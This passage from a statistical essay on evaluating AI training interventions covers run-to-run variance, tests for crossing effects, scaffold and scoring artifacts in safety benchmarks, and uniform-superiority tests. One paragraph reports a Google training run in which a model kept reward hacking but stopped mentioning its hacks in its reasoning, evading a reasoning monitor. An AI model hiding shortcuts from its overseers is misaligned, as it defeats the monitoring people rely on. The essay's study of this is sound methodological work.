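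The safety result was the least stable. On ten prompts that a model should refuse, refusals appeared to fall by 10 points after STaR training, the equivalent of one prompt. In three tests of the same checkpoints with 50 prompts, refusals fell by 5.0, 1.0 and 0.5 points after STaR training, and by 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points after majority-vote training. Only the sampling of answers differed between the tests, but the 11.5-point fall was statistically significant, so a researcher who had run only that test could have published a safety finding.

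Xu and colleagues conclude that any change is smaller than about 11 points, which is a little too strong. Eleven points is roughly the smallest change that the probe would detect 80% of the time, so the probe could still miss a larger one, and the confidence interval for the middle test extended to a fall of almost 20 points.

The table below lists the seven mistakes they identified and the added cost of each control.

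| Mistake | False conclusion | Control | Added cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One answer per problem | An unchanged model loses more problems than it gains | Many answers per problem, and an unchanged model as baseline | $27 |
| One success counts as a new ability | Majority-vote training brings 14% of unreached problems within reach | The same count on the unchanged model | $0 |
| Fixed limit on answer length | Distillation does the most damage | A record of how many answers get cut off | $0 |
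| Too few problems | The two self-training methods don't differ | A power calculation beforehand | $88 |
| One training run | Majority-vote training does less damage than STaR | At least three seeds | $282 |
| Ten refusal prompts | Self-training lowers refusals by 10 points | A larger set of prompts | $2 |
| Baseline measured once | Requiring two successes removes all false gains | Every evaluation of the untrained model as a baseline | $0 |

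The mistake about answer length arose because the distilled model copied its teacher's long-winded style and hit the length limit, so the grader marked many unfinished answers wrong. The controls listed at $0 only reanalyze existing records, but a study with fewer trained versions would have to pay for some of the baseline evaluations. The dedicated runs on unchanged models cost $340 of the study's $3,171 total.

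### When a second run is too expensive

Developers of frontier models may object that repeating the training is too expensive. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) called full repetition "prohibitively expensive" even for much smaller models. Fraser and colleagues note that researchers usually run fine-tuning experiments only once because of the cost. The objection is strongest for interventions in pretraining, like the one Sam and colleagues studied. Developers can repeat such training on small models, but they then have to assume that large models vary about as much from run to run.

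Many interventions change only a later, cheaper stage of training, which developers can repeat from the same starting model. The $282 in the table paid for four more runs, or about $70 each. The conclusion then applies to that starting model, and other starting models might respond differently.

Researchers who can do only a few runs should vary more than the seed. Bouthillier and colleagues measured each source of variation separately on five machine-learning tasks. Resampling the training data contributed the most variance, and the initial weights usually contributed less than half as much. Ideally, researchers would also repeat the search for good training settings in every run. But Bouthillier and colleagues found that searching once, then varying as many of the other sources as possible together, came close to the ideal with about a fiftieth of the computation.

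A researcher with only one run can still calculate how much variation between runs would make a result no longer significant. The loss in H stops being significant if the standard deviation between runs exceeds about 1.6 points, and the gain in A if it exceeds about 3.0. Both would remain significant with variation like STaR's in the mathematics study, but neither would with variation like that of majority-vote training. Publishing these limits requires no extra runs, and it lets readers who know how much similar runs vary judge the claim for themselves.

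One run fully supports a claim about its own checkpoint. That is the claim that matters for a release decision, because users get that checkpoint and not an average over seeds. A developer about to release the model should therefore accept the z of −2.5 in H as it stands. One run can also show that a method can produce a worse model, though not how often it does. Showing that a method is dependable takes many more runs. Even if five runs all turn out well, the 95% upper confidence limit on the chance of a bad run is still 45%.

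A method that works on average can still fail in a particular run, so Bouthillier and colleagues recommend estimating how likely one method is to beat another in a single run. Suppose the true average improvement in condition D is 3 points, with a standard deviation of 3 points between runs. If the effects are normally distributed, about one run in six makes the model worse there. A developer who retrains the model therefore has to test the new checkpoint, even if the method has a good record.

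## Whether a reversal is real

In the invented table, the model got worse in conditions G and H. This could be chance. It could also come from the *measuring instrument*, meaning the prompt format, scoring rule and judge that turn the model's behavior into a number. Or the intervention may really help in some conditions and do harm in others, which is a *crossing effect*. Testing more items reduces chance error and a better instrument reduces measurement error, but neither removes a crossing effect.

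### How often chance produces a negative cell

Suppose that the intervention truly lowers the failure rate by 2 points in all eight conditions. The standard error is also 2.0 points, so a cell comes out negative whenever its chance error exceeds one standard error in the wrong direction. Under a normal distribution, the probability of this is 0.159. The probability that all eight cells avoid it is

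(1 − 0.159)⁸ ≈ 0.25,

so at least one cell is negative about 75% of the time. Two or more are negative 37% of the time. Even an intervention that helps equally everywhere will therefore usually produce a reversal in a table of this size, and two reversals are nothing unusual.

The size of a reversal is more informative. If the true improvement were 2 points in every cell, H's −5 would require a chance error of 7 points, or 3.5 standard errors. A table of eight cells would contain a result that low only about 0.2% of the time, so a uniform improvement easily explains G but not H. With 1,600 items per condition instead of 400, the standard error would fall from 2.0 points to 1.0, and the probability of at least one negative cell would fall from 75% to 17%.

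These figures assume that the cells' errors are independent. If a researcher uses the same items in several prompt formats, an unlucky choice of items affects several cells at once. Tables with no reversals and tables with many reversals then both become more common.

### Variation in size and variation in direction

Medical statisticians know this problem from clinical trials, with subgroups of patients in place of conditions. *Estimating the Magnitude of Interaction* (Boos, Brownie and Zhang, 1996) uses Peto's 1982 distinction between quantitative and qualitative interaction. An effect varies in *size* (quantitative interaction) if the treatment helps some subgroups more than others but harms none. It varies in *direction* (qualitative interaction, or a crossing effect) if the treatment helps some subgroups and harms others. A treatment that helps half the subgroups and does nothing for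 the rest varies only in size, although Boos and colleagues think this pattern deserves investigation too.

The usual first step is a test for variation of either kind, known as Cochran's Q:

Q = Σ (D_i − D̄)² / SE_i²,

where D_i is the measured improvement in condition i and D̄ is their mean, with more weight on the more precise estimates. In the invented table all the standard errors are 2.0, so D̄ is the plain mean of 1.6 points. The squared deviations from it add up to 107.9, and dividing by 2.0² gives Q = 27.0. Conditions A and H contribute two thirds of that.

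If the true improvement were the same in every condition, Q would follow a chi-squared distribution with seven degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of conditions. Q would average 7 and reach 27.0 only about three times in 10,000. Chance alone is therefore a poor explanation for the differences between the eight conditions.

A significant Q can still reflect unimportant variation, because a large enough evaluation will detect even tiny differences. The researcher should also estimate the spread of the true improvements, *tau* (τ), which meta-analysts use in random-effects averages. Subtracting the variance that chance would produce from the variance of the measured improvements gives

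τ² = 107.9/7 − 2.0² ≈ 15.4 − 4.0 = 11.4,

so τ is about 3.4 points. Eight conditions determine it only roughly, and a 95% confidence interval runs from 1.7 to 7.7 points.

Boos and colleagues divide this spread by the size of the average improvement and call the result the *interaction magnitude*. They suggest comparing the lower end of its confidence interval with 0.5, a possible threshold for concern. The estimate for the invented table is 2.1. If the true improvements followed a normal distribution with that spread, the intervention would do harm in about a third of conditions. But a normal distribution always extends below zero, so this calculation assumes a crossing effect instead of testing for one.

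All these figures describe one checkpoint. If we include the same 3-point standard deviation between training runs as before, and assume this variation is independent in each condition, Q falls to 8.3 and p rises to 0.31. If the claim is about the training method rather than this checkpoint, variation between runs could explain all the differences in the table.

### The Gail-Simon test

In 1985, Gail and Simon published a test for variation in direction. Its null hypothesis is that there is no crossing effect, so the true improvements are either all zero or above, or all zero or below. The researcher squares each condition's z and adds up the squares separately for the positive and the negative cells:

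Positive cells: (7² + 5² + 4² + 3² + 1²)/2.0² = 25.0

Negative cells: (2² + 5²)/2.0² = 7.25

The test statistic is the smaller sum, 7.25, because a crossing effect requires convincing evidence in both directions.

To calculate p, Gail and Simon used the situation without a crossing effect that is most likely to look like one. One condition has an enormous benefit and the true improvement in the other seven is exactly zero. Each of those seven is then equally likely to come out positive or negative. If h of them are negative, their squares add up to a chi-squared variable with h degrees of freedom. Averaging over the possible values of h gives

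p = Σ (from h = 1 to 7) [C(7, h)/2⁷] × P(χ²_h > 7.25) ≈ 0.11,

where C(7, h) is the number of ways to choose h conditions out of seven. For example, exactly three of the seven are negative 27% of the time, and their squares then exceed 7.25 in 6.4% of cases.

The result is not significant at the 5% level, which would require the smaller sum to exceed about 9.3. A loss of 5.8 points in H instead of 5 would have been enough. This is compatible with the significant Q, because the true improvements could be 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 points in A to E and zero in the other three conditions, with the loss in H due to chance. The effects differ, but the table does not establish that any of them is harmful.

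Standard statistical software includes the formula. The SAS documentation page *Gail-Simon Test for Qualitative Interactions* describes a version for differences between two groups' failure rates. In a trial, the groups consist of different patients, so a researcher with paired items has to substitute the paired standard errors. With unpaired standard errors, the statistic for the invented table would be 2.7 and p would be about 0.5.

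### Why the test often misses crossing effects

Boos and colleagues show how little power the Gail-Simon test can have, using a ten-hospital trial large enough to detect its average effect 80% of the time. In two of the hospitals, the treatment does as much harm as it does good on average. The test can't have more power than the best possible test on those two hospitals alone. The expected z is 2.8 for the whole trial. For the two hospitals, which have a fifth of the patients, it is 2.8 × √0.2 ≈ 1.25. That is below the 1.645 that a one-sided test requires, so the power is at most 35%. If the treatment does harm in only one hospital, the power is at most 22%.

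The invented table has the same problem on a smaller scale. Even if the true improvements exactly matched the measured ones, an evaluation with 400 new items per condition would give a significant Gail-Simon result only about half the time. Boos and colleagues warn that a non-significant result can lead researchers to dismiss variation that matters.

In 1993, Piantadosi and Gail proposed an alternative, the *range test*, which uses only the largest and smallest z-scores. It finds a crossing effect if the largest is above a threshold and the smallest is below the negative of that threshold. For eight conditions, the threshold is about 2.44. A's z of 3.5 is well above 2.44 and H's z of −2.5 is just below −2.44, so the test finds a crossing effect, with a p-value of about 0.04.

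The two tests therefore give different results for the invented table. The range test is better at finding harm concentrated in one condition, while the Gail-Simon test can combine several smaller losses, and neither is better in general. Boos and colleagues simulated 1,000 trials for each of six patterns of crossing effects. With large effects in both directions, the Gail-Simon test detected the crossing in 54% to 76% of trials and the range test in 58% to 82%. In the other four patterns, neither test detected it in more than 19% of trials. In one of those four, Cochran's Q was significant in 77% of trials, the range test in 8% and the Gail-Simon test in 4%.

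A researcher who runs both tests and reports the significant one will find too many crossing effects, so they need to choose the test before seeing the results. If nobody chose in advance, the sensible reading of p-values of 0.04 and 0.11 is that harm in H is plausible but unproven.

Collecting new items for H is a better use of effort than looking for a third test. The researcher has now chosen H before seeing the new data, so an ordinary paired test on the new items is enough. That test would detect a true loss of 5 points about 70% of the time with 400 new items and about 98% of the time with 1,000. But new items won't reveal an error in the instrument.

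### When the measuring instrument produces the reversal

Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, studied how much safety scores depend on the way researchers obtain them. A *scaffold* is software that controls how a model works on a task, for example by calling it several times. Gringras gave six models the same safety questions directly and through three scaffolds:

- ReAct lets the model alternate between reasoning and simple tools, such as a calculator.
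- The multi-agent scaffold has a second copy of the model criticize the answer, which the first copy may then revise once.
- Map-reduce splits the question into sub-questions, has separate "worker" calls answer them, and combines their answers in a final call.

The questions came from four sources. BBQ tests for social bias, and TruthfulQA tests for common misconceptions. XSTest and OR-Bench, which Gringras combined, test whether a model refuses the right requests. A set of opinion questions tests for *sycophancy*, the tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. Gringras analyzed 60,112 answers. The hypotheses and analysis were registered in advance, although the sycophancy questions came in a later addendum.

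Averaged across the four tests, ReAct and the multi-agent scaffold each lowered the share of safe answers by 0.8 percentage points, and map-reduce lowered it by 7.3. But map-reduce's effect varied widely by test. In paired comparisons, scores fell by 19.4 points on TruthfulQA and 8.3 on BBQ, barely changed on sycophancy, and rose by 6.7 on the refusal test. The confidence intervals are narrow enough to rule out chance for both the drops and the gain, so any test for effects in opposite directions would be significant.

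TruthfulQA and BBQ are multiple-choice tests, and the map-reduce scaffold usually dropped the answer options when it split up the question, so the lower scores don't mean the models became less truthful. When Gringras traced the calls, markers such as "(A)" appeared in 75 of 150 inputs to the splitting step but in only 8 of 423 inputs to the workers. The final call still had the options, but it had to combine answers from workers that mostly hadn't received them.

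Gringras then gave the options back to the workers on 200 questions from the two tests. This recovered 91% of the loss for Claude Opus 4.6, between 40% and 66% for DeepSeek V3.2, Mistral Large 2 and GPT-5.2, and none of Llama 4's 7.5-point loss. The restored options came with an instruction to consider them, which may have helped by itself, so these percentages don't cleanly measure the effect of the missing options. Even so, much of the apparent harm seems to have come from an altered test. The loss still matters to anyone who plans to put multiple-choice questions through this scaffold.

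A separate experiment measured the effect of the format. Five models answered 220 questions both as multiple choice and in their own words, and every call included the full question. The table shows the share of safe or correct answers. The last two rows cover factual knowledge instead of safety.

| Test | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
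| TruthfulQA | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

The differences combine the effects of format and scoring, because a program scored the multiple-choice answers while an AI judge graded the open-ended ones. Only ten questions tested facts about AI, so the small difference on those questions means little.

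A format gap, like a judge's strictness, cancels out if it is the same before and after an intervention. It distorts the comparison when the intervention changes the format, as map-reduce does, or when the gap depends on the model. On sycophancy, the gap ranged from 2.9 points for GPT-5.2 to 32.9 for Opus 4.6, so the least sycophantic model was GPT-5.2 in multiple choice but Opus 4.6 in open-ended answers. If training can also change a model's gap, an intervention could look helpful in one format and harmful in the other.

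### Opposite movements on the same questions

In the study's most striking reversal, map-reduce had opposite effects on two models given the same 500 sycophancy questions. It lowered Opus 4.6's share of non-sycophantic answers by 16.8 points, from 49.0% to 32.2%, and raised Llama 4's by 18.8 points, from 11.0% to 29.8%. The average change across five models was only +0.4 points.

Chance can't explain the reversal. The Gail-Simon test keeps separate sums for negative and positive results, and with five models both must exceed 6.5. Even with the unpaired standard error, Opus 4.6's loss adds about 30 to the negative sum and Llama 4's gain adds more than 50 to the positive one. The scoring was also the same throughout, since the final answer was always multiple choice.

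The explanation is less certain. Each question includes a description of the user, and in an exploratory analysis Gringras searched the sub-questions for the user's politics, values or opinions. These details appeared for half of Opus 4.6's items and a quarter of Llama 4's. Opus 4.6 gave a non-sycophantic answer 18.7% of the time when they appeared and 46.0% when they didn't. The 46.0% figure is close to its score without a scaffold. This is consistent with some models passing on more of the social pressure when they split up a question. But the questions whose sub-questions included these details may have been harder to answer independently.

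Opus 4.6 was also the main tool Gringras used to build the evaluation software, and an earlier Claude model wrote the sycophancy questions. Leaving Opus 4.6 out of the main analysis shrinks map-reduce's average effect from −7.3 to −5.6 points, so the negative average doesn't depend on that model. But the contrast between Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 needs replication with independently written software and questions, because it depends on Opus 4.6's results.

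### A scoring rule that reversed findings

An earlier version of Gringras's study departed from the registered plan and identified refusals by searching answers for certain phrases. The current version uses an AI judge, Gemini 3 Flash. The two methods agreed poorly over 11,622 answers, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.35, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The phrase search would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. It measured DeepSeek V3.2 as becoming 14.2 points less strict on borderline requests, whereas the judge measured it as becoming 3.6 points stricter. The phrase search also flagged 39.3% of intermediate steps as leaking information, while the judge flagged 4.4%. Scaffolds produce long passages of reasoning, which the phrase search could misclassify as partial compliance. Its errors therefore differed between the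 conditions Gringras was comparing, so they didn't cancel out.

The judge's verdicts are also open to doubt. Opus 4.6, as a second judge, gave the same verdict about 95% of the time, with a kappa of 0.86. In a check with GPT-5.2 on 50 answers from the refusal test, kappa was only 0.49.

The treatment of unreadable answers can change the sign of a result. On the multiple-choice tests, ReAct appeared to make Gemini 3 Pro 1.6 points worse when Gringras counted unreadable answers as unsafe, and 0.6 points better when Gringras left them out. In a side experiment, a program meant to find the chosen letter sometimes mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer, which widened the gap between two scaffolds from 15 points to 48. Gringras found the error by reading the answers.

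A researcher can do the same with H in an afternoon by reading both answers to each of the 64 items whose verdict changed. If many of the 42 broken items turn out to have acceptable answers in an unfamiliar style, the scoring rule needs fixing before anyone collects more data.

### Whether a composite score is reliable

Developers might average many tests into one safety score to avoid these problems. Gringras estimated how reliable such a score would be with a *generalizability coefficient*, G. G is the share of the variation in models' average scores that comes from lasting differences between the models rather than from the particular tests and scaffolds. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher value means that the models' ranking is more likely to hold if the tests change.

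The estimate was 0.251, with a 95% confidence interval from 0 to 0.879. It was 0.58 without the sycophancy test and 0.00 before Gringras excluded faulty records. Gringras projects a G of 0.51 for a larger evaluation with 12 tests and eight scaffolds.

Gringras concludes that a single score should not decide whether a developer releases a model, but the evidence supports only the weaker claim that nobody has shown this score to be reliable enough. The interval for G, estimated from five models, includes values that would make the score useless and values that would make it very good. G measures how well a score ranks different models, and a score that ranks them poorly could still detect a change in one model after an intervention.

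### Reversals with a known mechanism

Some reversals remain after these checks, and they are more credible when there is an explanation of how they arise. The multi-agent scaffold produced one within BBQ. On ambiguous questions, where the correct answer is that the passage doesn't contain enough information, the scaffold raised accuracy from 96.8% to 98.6%. On questions where the passage does contain the answer, accuracy fell from 84.9% to 67.9%. Both kinds of question have the same format and scoring, and the scaffold keeps the answer options.

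The likely cause is the critic, whose instructions tell it to look for bias. In a follow-up on 300 BBQ questions, Gringras kept the number of calls the same and changed only how strongly the instructions emphasized bias. With the mildest instructions, accuracy stayed within 4 points of the score without a review. With the strongest, it fell in all six models, by between 2.3 and 22.0 points. The models answered "unknown" to 31.6% of the questions that had an answer, up from 9.4%. Gringras reports these results without the planned significance tests, but the pattern is clear enough. Whether more caution helps or does harm depends on whether the cautious answer is correct, so a developer who wants to use the scaffold selectively can predict where else the harm should appear.

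Google found a reversal between two measures of *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score in training through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and not part of any production model. During training, features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more common, and the share of hacks that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Yet the frequency of terms related to hacking in the reasoning fell by 61%, which would look like a large improvement on its own.

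If the 26% rise is in the number of hacks, there were 126 hacks by the end for every 100 at the start. The model didn't mention about 46 of those, compared with 11 at the start, while the number it did mention fell only from 89 to 80. Someone monitoring the reasoning would therefore have missed about four times as many hacks.

Training could reduce the penalty by removing mentions of the shortcuts while leaving the shortcuts in place. Google compared this run with a similar one in which the penalty did not apply to the reasoning, and the mentions stayed roughly constant in that run. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although with one run of each kind, some of the difference could be due to the seed. Dragan and Popa cite the case as an example of why Google does not penalize what a model writes in its reasoning.

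The favorable number was misleading here because the intervention had changed the instrument. The 7-point gain in condition A could be misleading for the same reason if, for example, the intervention taught the model to avoid phrases that the judge associates with failure. The researcher should therefore read the 46 fixed items in A as carefully as the 42 broken ones in H.

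## Better on average or better everywhere

Suppose the researcher has read the changed answers in A and H and found nothing wrong with the scoring. The researcher still has to draw one conclusion from the eight improvements. Economists have the same difficulty when one forecasting method does better at some horizons (how far ahead it predicts) and worse at others. Quaedvlieg (2019), in *Multi-Horizon Forecast Comparison*, describes how testing each horizon separately can give conflicting results. One model might be significantly better two and five periods ahead and its rival three periods ahead, with no significant difference at other horizons.

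Quaedvlieg therefore tests all horizons together and defines two ways of being better. With conditions in place of horizons, let μ_i be the true improvement in condition i. *Average superiority* means that

w_1μ_1 + w_2μ_2 + … + w_8μ_8 > 0,

where the weights w add up to 1. *Uniform superiority* means that

min(μ_1, μ_2, …, μ_8) > 0,

so even the smallest true improvement is positive. These two definitions make precise the claims that the intervention helped on average and that it helped everywhere.

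The test of average superiority is a Diebold-Mariano test on the weighted average. With equal weights, the average in the invented table is 1.6 points. Each condition has its own items, so the errors are independent and the standard error of the average is 2.0/√8 ≈ 0.7 points, which gives a z of 2.3 and a p of 0.02. If the researcher had instead put the same 400 items into eight prompt formats, the errors would be correlated. With a correlation of 0.5, the standard error would be 1.5 points and z would be only 1.1. Quaedvlieg accounts for correlation by calculating the standard error from the averaged series. A researcher with shared items can similarly average each item's eight scores and calculate the standard error from those averages.

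For uniform superiority, the statistic is the smallest of the separate z-scores. In the invented table that is H's, −2.5.

### The critical value for the smallest z

The smallest of many z-scores will often be low by chance, so Quaedvlieg considered the ordinary one-sided threshold of 1.645 too strict and instead set the threshold with a bootstrap, which repeatedly resamples blocks of the data. With many horizons, this threshold can be negative. For eight independent conditions it would be about −0.49. If the intervention did nothing anywhere, all eight z-scores would exceed that value in 5% of evaluations.

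Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2023), in *Multi-horizon uniform superior predictive ability revisited*, showed that this threshold is much too low. Both papers test whether the minimum is above zero. Monschang and colleagues state the null hypothesis as a minimum of zero or less, meaning that the supposedly better method has no advantage at one or more horizons. Quaedvlieg calculates the threshold as if there were no difference at any horizon, which is only one of the situations this null covers, and one in which a false positive is relatively unlikely.

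The dangerous case is when an intervention does nothing in one condition and helps a great deal in the other seven. Those seven will almost certainly have high z-scores, so the smallest z almost always comes from the condition where the intervention does nothing. That z follows the standard normal distribution, so the correct threshold is the usual 1.645. With a threshold of −0.49, the researcher would wrongly claim that the intervention is better in every condition 69% of the time. If the intervention did 2 points of harm in that one condition, the researcher would still make the claim 30% of the time.

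In one set-up in Quaedvlieg's own simulations, a model was truly worse at the first horizon and better at all the others. A test with a nominal error rate of 5% still wrongly found it uniformly superior in up to 20% of the simulated samples.

The invented table also shows the problem if we leave out G and H. The smallest z in A to F is exactly zero, in F. For six independent conditions, the lower threshold is −0.27, and a smallest z of zero gives a p of 1/64, or about 0.016. Under the test, we would conclude that the intervention was better in all six conditions, although it fixed 32 items and broke 32 in F.

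The correction changes published findings. Quaedvlieg had compared two ways of forecasting economic series several months ahead, repeating a one-month forecast (iterated) and fitting a separate model for each horizon (direct). Monschang and colleagues rechecked four series for which Quaedvlieg had reported uniform superiority, three in favor of iterated forecasts and one in favor of direct ones. With normal critical values, only two of the series still had significant results, and only when the comparison stopped at two months. The horizons start at two months, so those tests cover a single horizon.

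The original results may still be true, although Monschang and colleagues call them "statistically invalid". In one series, on interest rates, the iterated forecasts did better at every horizon and may well be uniformly superior, but the evidence is inconclusive. Quaedvlieg also reported that iterated forecasts were uniformly superior in about 20% of all 170 series. That figure depends on the same low thresholds, but the finding that they were better on average in 50% to 70% of the series does not. The journal that published Quaedvlieg's test has since published the correction, as Monschang, Trede and Wilfling (2026).

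One of Quaedvlieg's results was odd even at the time. For a series of bond yields, direct forecasts came out as uniformly superior but, at most horizons, not superior on average. That is logically impossible for the true values, and with the correct threshold it is impossible for the test results too. If every improvement exceeds 1.645 of its own standard errors, the average improvement exceeds 1.645 times the average standard error. The standard error of the average improvement is never larger than the average standard error, so the average improvement also exceeds 1.645 of its own standard errors.

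Software still uses the old thresholds. In the example for MultiHorizonSPA, an R package, a smallest z of 0.08 gets a p-value of 0.002, whereas the normal distribution gives 0.47. The documentation for another package, forecastdom, states the null differently, saying that the benchmark is at least as good as its competitor at *every* horizon. The low threshold is valid for that null, but rejecting that null shows only that the competitor helped somewhere, meaning it is better at one or more horizons.

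### Requiring a pass in every condition

Under the corrected procedure, the researcher tests each condition at the one-sided 5% level and claims that the intervention helped everywhere only if all eight results are significant. Statisticians call this an *intersection-union test*. *Familial inference* (2022) credits it to Berger in 1982 and notes that it is generally conservative.

Eight tests would normally require a correction for multiple testing, but this rule doesn't need one because it requires all eight to pass. If the claim that the intervention helps everywhere is false, there is at least one condition where it doesn't help. The test in that condition would pass by luck at most 5% of the time, and requiring the other seven to pass as well can't make a false claim more likely. A claim that the intervention helped somewhere does need a correction, because each added test is another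 chance of a lucky pass.

The price is low power. Suppose that the intervention truly lowers the failure rate by 5 points in all eight conditions. Each test then passes 80% of the time, so with independent items all eight pass only

0.80⁸ ≈ 17%

of the time. Medical regulators can be stricter still. Offen and colleagues, in *Multiple Co-primary Endpoints*, a report by an expert team of the US drug industry's trade association, write that for quite a few disorders a drug must have a significant effect on several outcomes, each at the one-sided 2.5% level. At that level, the same 5-point improvement would pass all eight tests 6% of the time.

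The researcher needs about 800 items per condition, instead of 400, to have an 80% chance of establishing a uniform gain of 5 points at the 5% level. A uniform gain of 3 points requires about 2,250. Failing the test is therefore weak evidence against an intervention being better everywhere when its smallest z is merely low, as F's is. H's smallest z of −2.5 is much stronger evidence against it.

Monschang and colleagues suggest a weaker concept, *majorized superiority*, which also avoids the choice of weights. The researcher sorts each version's expected losses from smallest to largest and compares the running totals. The totals are 30, 60, 90 and so on up to 240 before the intervention, and 23, 48, 74 and so on up to 227 afterwards. They are lower at every step, so by the measured rates the intervention qualifies despite G and H. But this shows only that the mean fell, because the test is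 equivalent to comparing plain means when the failure rates before the intervention are all equal, as they are here. A cautious developer would rather start from the worst condition, and the intervention then fails at the first step because the largest loss rose from 30 to 35.

### Which conditions the average covers

The average improvement is 1.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.2 to 3.0. The interval accounts for how much the average could vary if different items were drawn for the same eight conditions, so it can be used to support the claim that this checkpoint does better on average across conditions A to H.

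People often mean something broader, that the intervention helps in conditions *like* these. The eight are then a sample from a larger population of conditions, and another sample might have contained more conditions like H. The standard error has to include the spread of the true improvements, τ, which was about 3.4 points:

√[(3.4² + 2.0²)/8] ≈ 1.4 points.

This is a *random-effects* average. It is still 1.6 points, but z is now 1.2 and the interval runs from −1.1 to +4.3. That interval is slightly too narrow because there are so few conditions, and using Student's t distribution widens it to −1.7 to +4.9.

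A developer about to use the model in one new setting needs a *prediction interval*, a range for the true improvement in a single further condition. That depends on the spread between conditions as well as on the uncertainty in the average:

1.6 ± 2.45 × √(3.4² + 1.4²) ≈ 1.6 ± 9.0.

The factor 2.45 comes from the t distribution with six degrees of freedom, a common choice for eight conditions. The effect in the new condition could be anywhere from about −7 to +11 points, so the developer can tell almost nothing from the table about whether the intervention will help there. Testing more items would hardly narrow the interval, because most of its width comes from real differences between conditions.

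Spreading a fixed number of items over more conditions gives a more precise estimate of the population's average. Dividing the 3,200 items among 32 conditions instead of eight would cut the random-effects standard error from 1.4 to 0.9 points. It would make no difference to a claim about only the tested conditions.

All of this assumes that the conditions resemble a random sample from the population, which benchmarks rarely do. Researchers use the benchmarks that exist, and if all eight are English multiple-choice tests, neither interval applies to conversations in Greek.

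### Choosing the weights

Equal weights are also a choice, since Quaedvlieg notes that different weights correspond to different preferences of the person who will use the forecasts. Quaedvlieg also mentions "efficient" weights, which favor the most precisely measured horizons. These reduce noise, but in a safety evaluation they can accidentally change the claim. If A had 1,600 items and the other conditions 400 each, A would get four times the weight of any other condition, and the average would rise from 1.6 to 3.1 points with no change in the model's behavior. Pooling all the items and reporting a single failure rate has the same effect.

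For a release decision, the average should be weighted by use. The estimated average turns negative when H makes up more than about 34% of use, but that threshold is uncertain. Given the standard error, the average is significantly positive only when H's share is below about 16%, and significantly negative only when it is above about 71%. Between those shares, these data can't establish whether the intervention would do more good than harm. A developer who can show that H is 5% of traffic can therefore conclude that the intervention helps on average, but one who can only guess that H is "somewhere between a tenth and a third" can't, because much of that range is above 16%.

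When some failures do more harm than others, the weights need to reflect severity as well as frequency. If H is 10% of use but each failure there does five times as much harm as a failure elsewhere, H gets 36% of the weight and the average is slightly negative.

Yuan and colleagues used such severity ratings to evaluate a method of training models to give safe partial answers. A reasoning model rated each answer's harmfulness as negligible, low, moderate or high, based on how bad the harm could be and how likely it was, without seeing OpenAI's content policy. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 42.7% of the unsafe answers from o3, an older model trained to refuse, were moderately or highly harmful. For GPT-5 Thinking, which was trained with the new method, the figure was 14.7%. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so its rate of moderately or highly harmful answers among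 all answers was at most about a third of o3's.

Those two models differ in much more than their safety training. The controlled pair, which differed only in safety training, were about equally safe on the biological prompts, and the severity of their unsafe answers shifted in the same direction. For the full set of about 9,000 prompts, Yuan and colleagues also compared severity as a share of *all* answers, which is more useful, and again found a shift from more severe to less severe harm.

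The size of the benefit still depends on how we weight the ratings. Human reviewers rated answers from the controlled pair on a scale from 0 (unsafe) to 3 (safe), and the average rose from 2.51 to 2.57. If we count the distance from 3 as harm, harm fell by 12%. In the same ratings, the share of answers rated unsafe or borderline unsafe fell by roughly a quarter, and the share rated clearly unsafe fell by a third.

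Scales with evenly spaced numbers also understate rare disasters. Of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe biological answers, 3.7% were highly harmful and 11.0% were moderately harmful. If a highly harmful answer counts ten times as much as a moderately harmful one, the highly harmful answers together count more than three times as much as the moderately harmful ones. That weighting may be the right judgment about harm, but it makes the average depend on a small number of answers and increases its standard error.

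### An average that a single failure reduces to zero

Some researchers want one score without letting gains offset losses. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, gave AI agents such a score to maximize. For each benchmark b they calculated the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved,

closed(b) = (score − baseline)/(optimum − baseline),

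and then took the *geometric mean*, which multiplies the n shares together and takes the nth root. If any share is zero the product is zero, and they also count the overall score as zero when a benchmark gets worse.

In the invented table, each condition could improve by at most 30 points. A achieved 7/30 of its possible improvement, or 23%, and E achieved 3%. Over A to E, the geometric mean of these shares is 11% and the ordinary mean is 13%. The geometric mean is lower because the gains are uneven. Over all eight conditions, the geometric mean is zero because of F, G and H.

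A score that drops to zero if any condition gets worse makes sense as a target, since an agent can't raise it by sacrificing one benchmark for another. But it has two problems as evidence. An intervention that truly helps by 2 points in all eight conditions would still show a measured loss in at least one of them about 75% of the time, and so score zero. The score is also zero whether the loss in a condition is 0.1 points or 20.

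A positive score also does not establish that the intervention helped in every condition. The score is positive whenever the smallest measured improvement is above zero, which is the same as testing the smallest z against 0 instead of 1.645. If the intervention does nothing in one condition and helps a lot in all the others, the score is positive half the time.

### Three checks on a claim of superiority

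Most papers report a plain mean and claim more than it can establish. Oh (2026), in *Position: State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, proposes three quick checks on the model with the better mean, none of which needs new experiments:

- The *win rate* is the share of datasets on which that model does better. Oh counts 60% or less as a failure.
- The *effect size* is the mean difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences across datasets. A value of 0.2 or less fails.
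- The *breakdown point* is the smallest share of datasets whose removal would eliminate the lead, starting with the most favorable. Again, 0.2 or less fails.

Oh calls a comparison fragile if it fails any of them. The table shows the results for every pair of the top 20 models (14 for TSFM-Bench) on ten public leaderboards. TabArena and TSFM-Bench appear more than once because Oh analyzed their task types or error measures separately.

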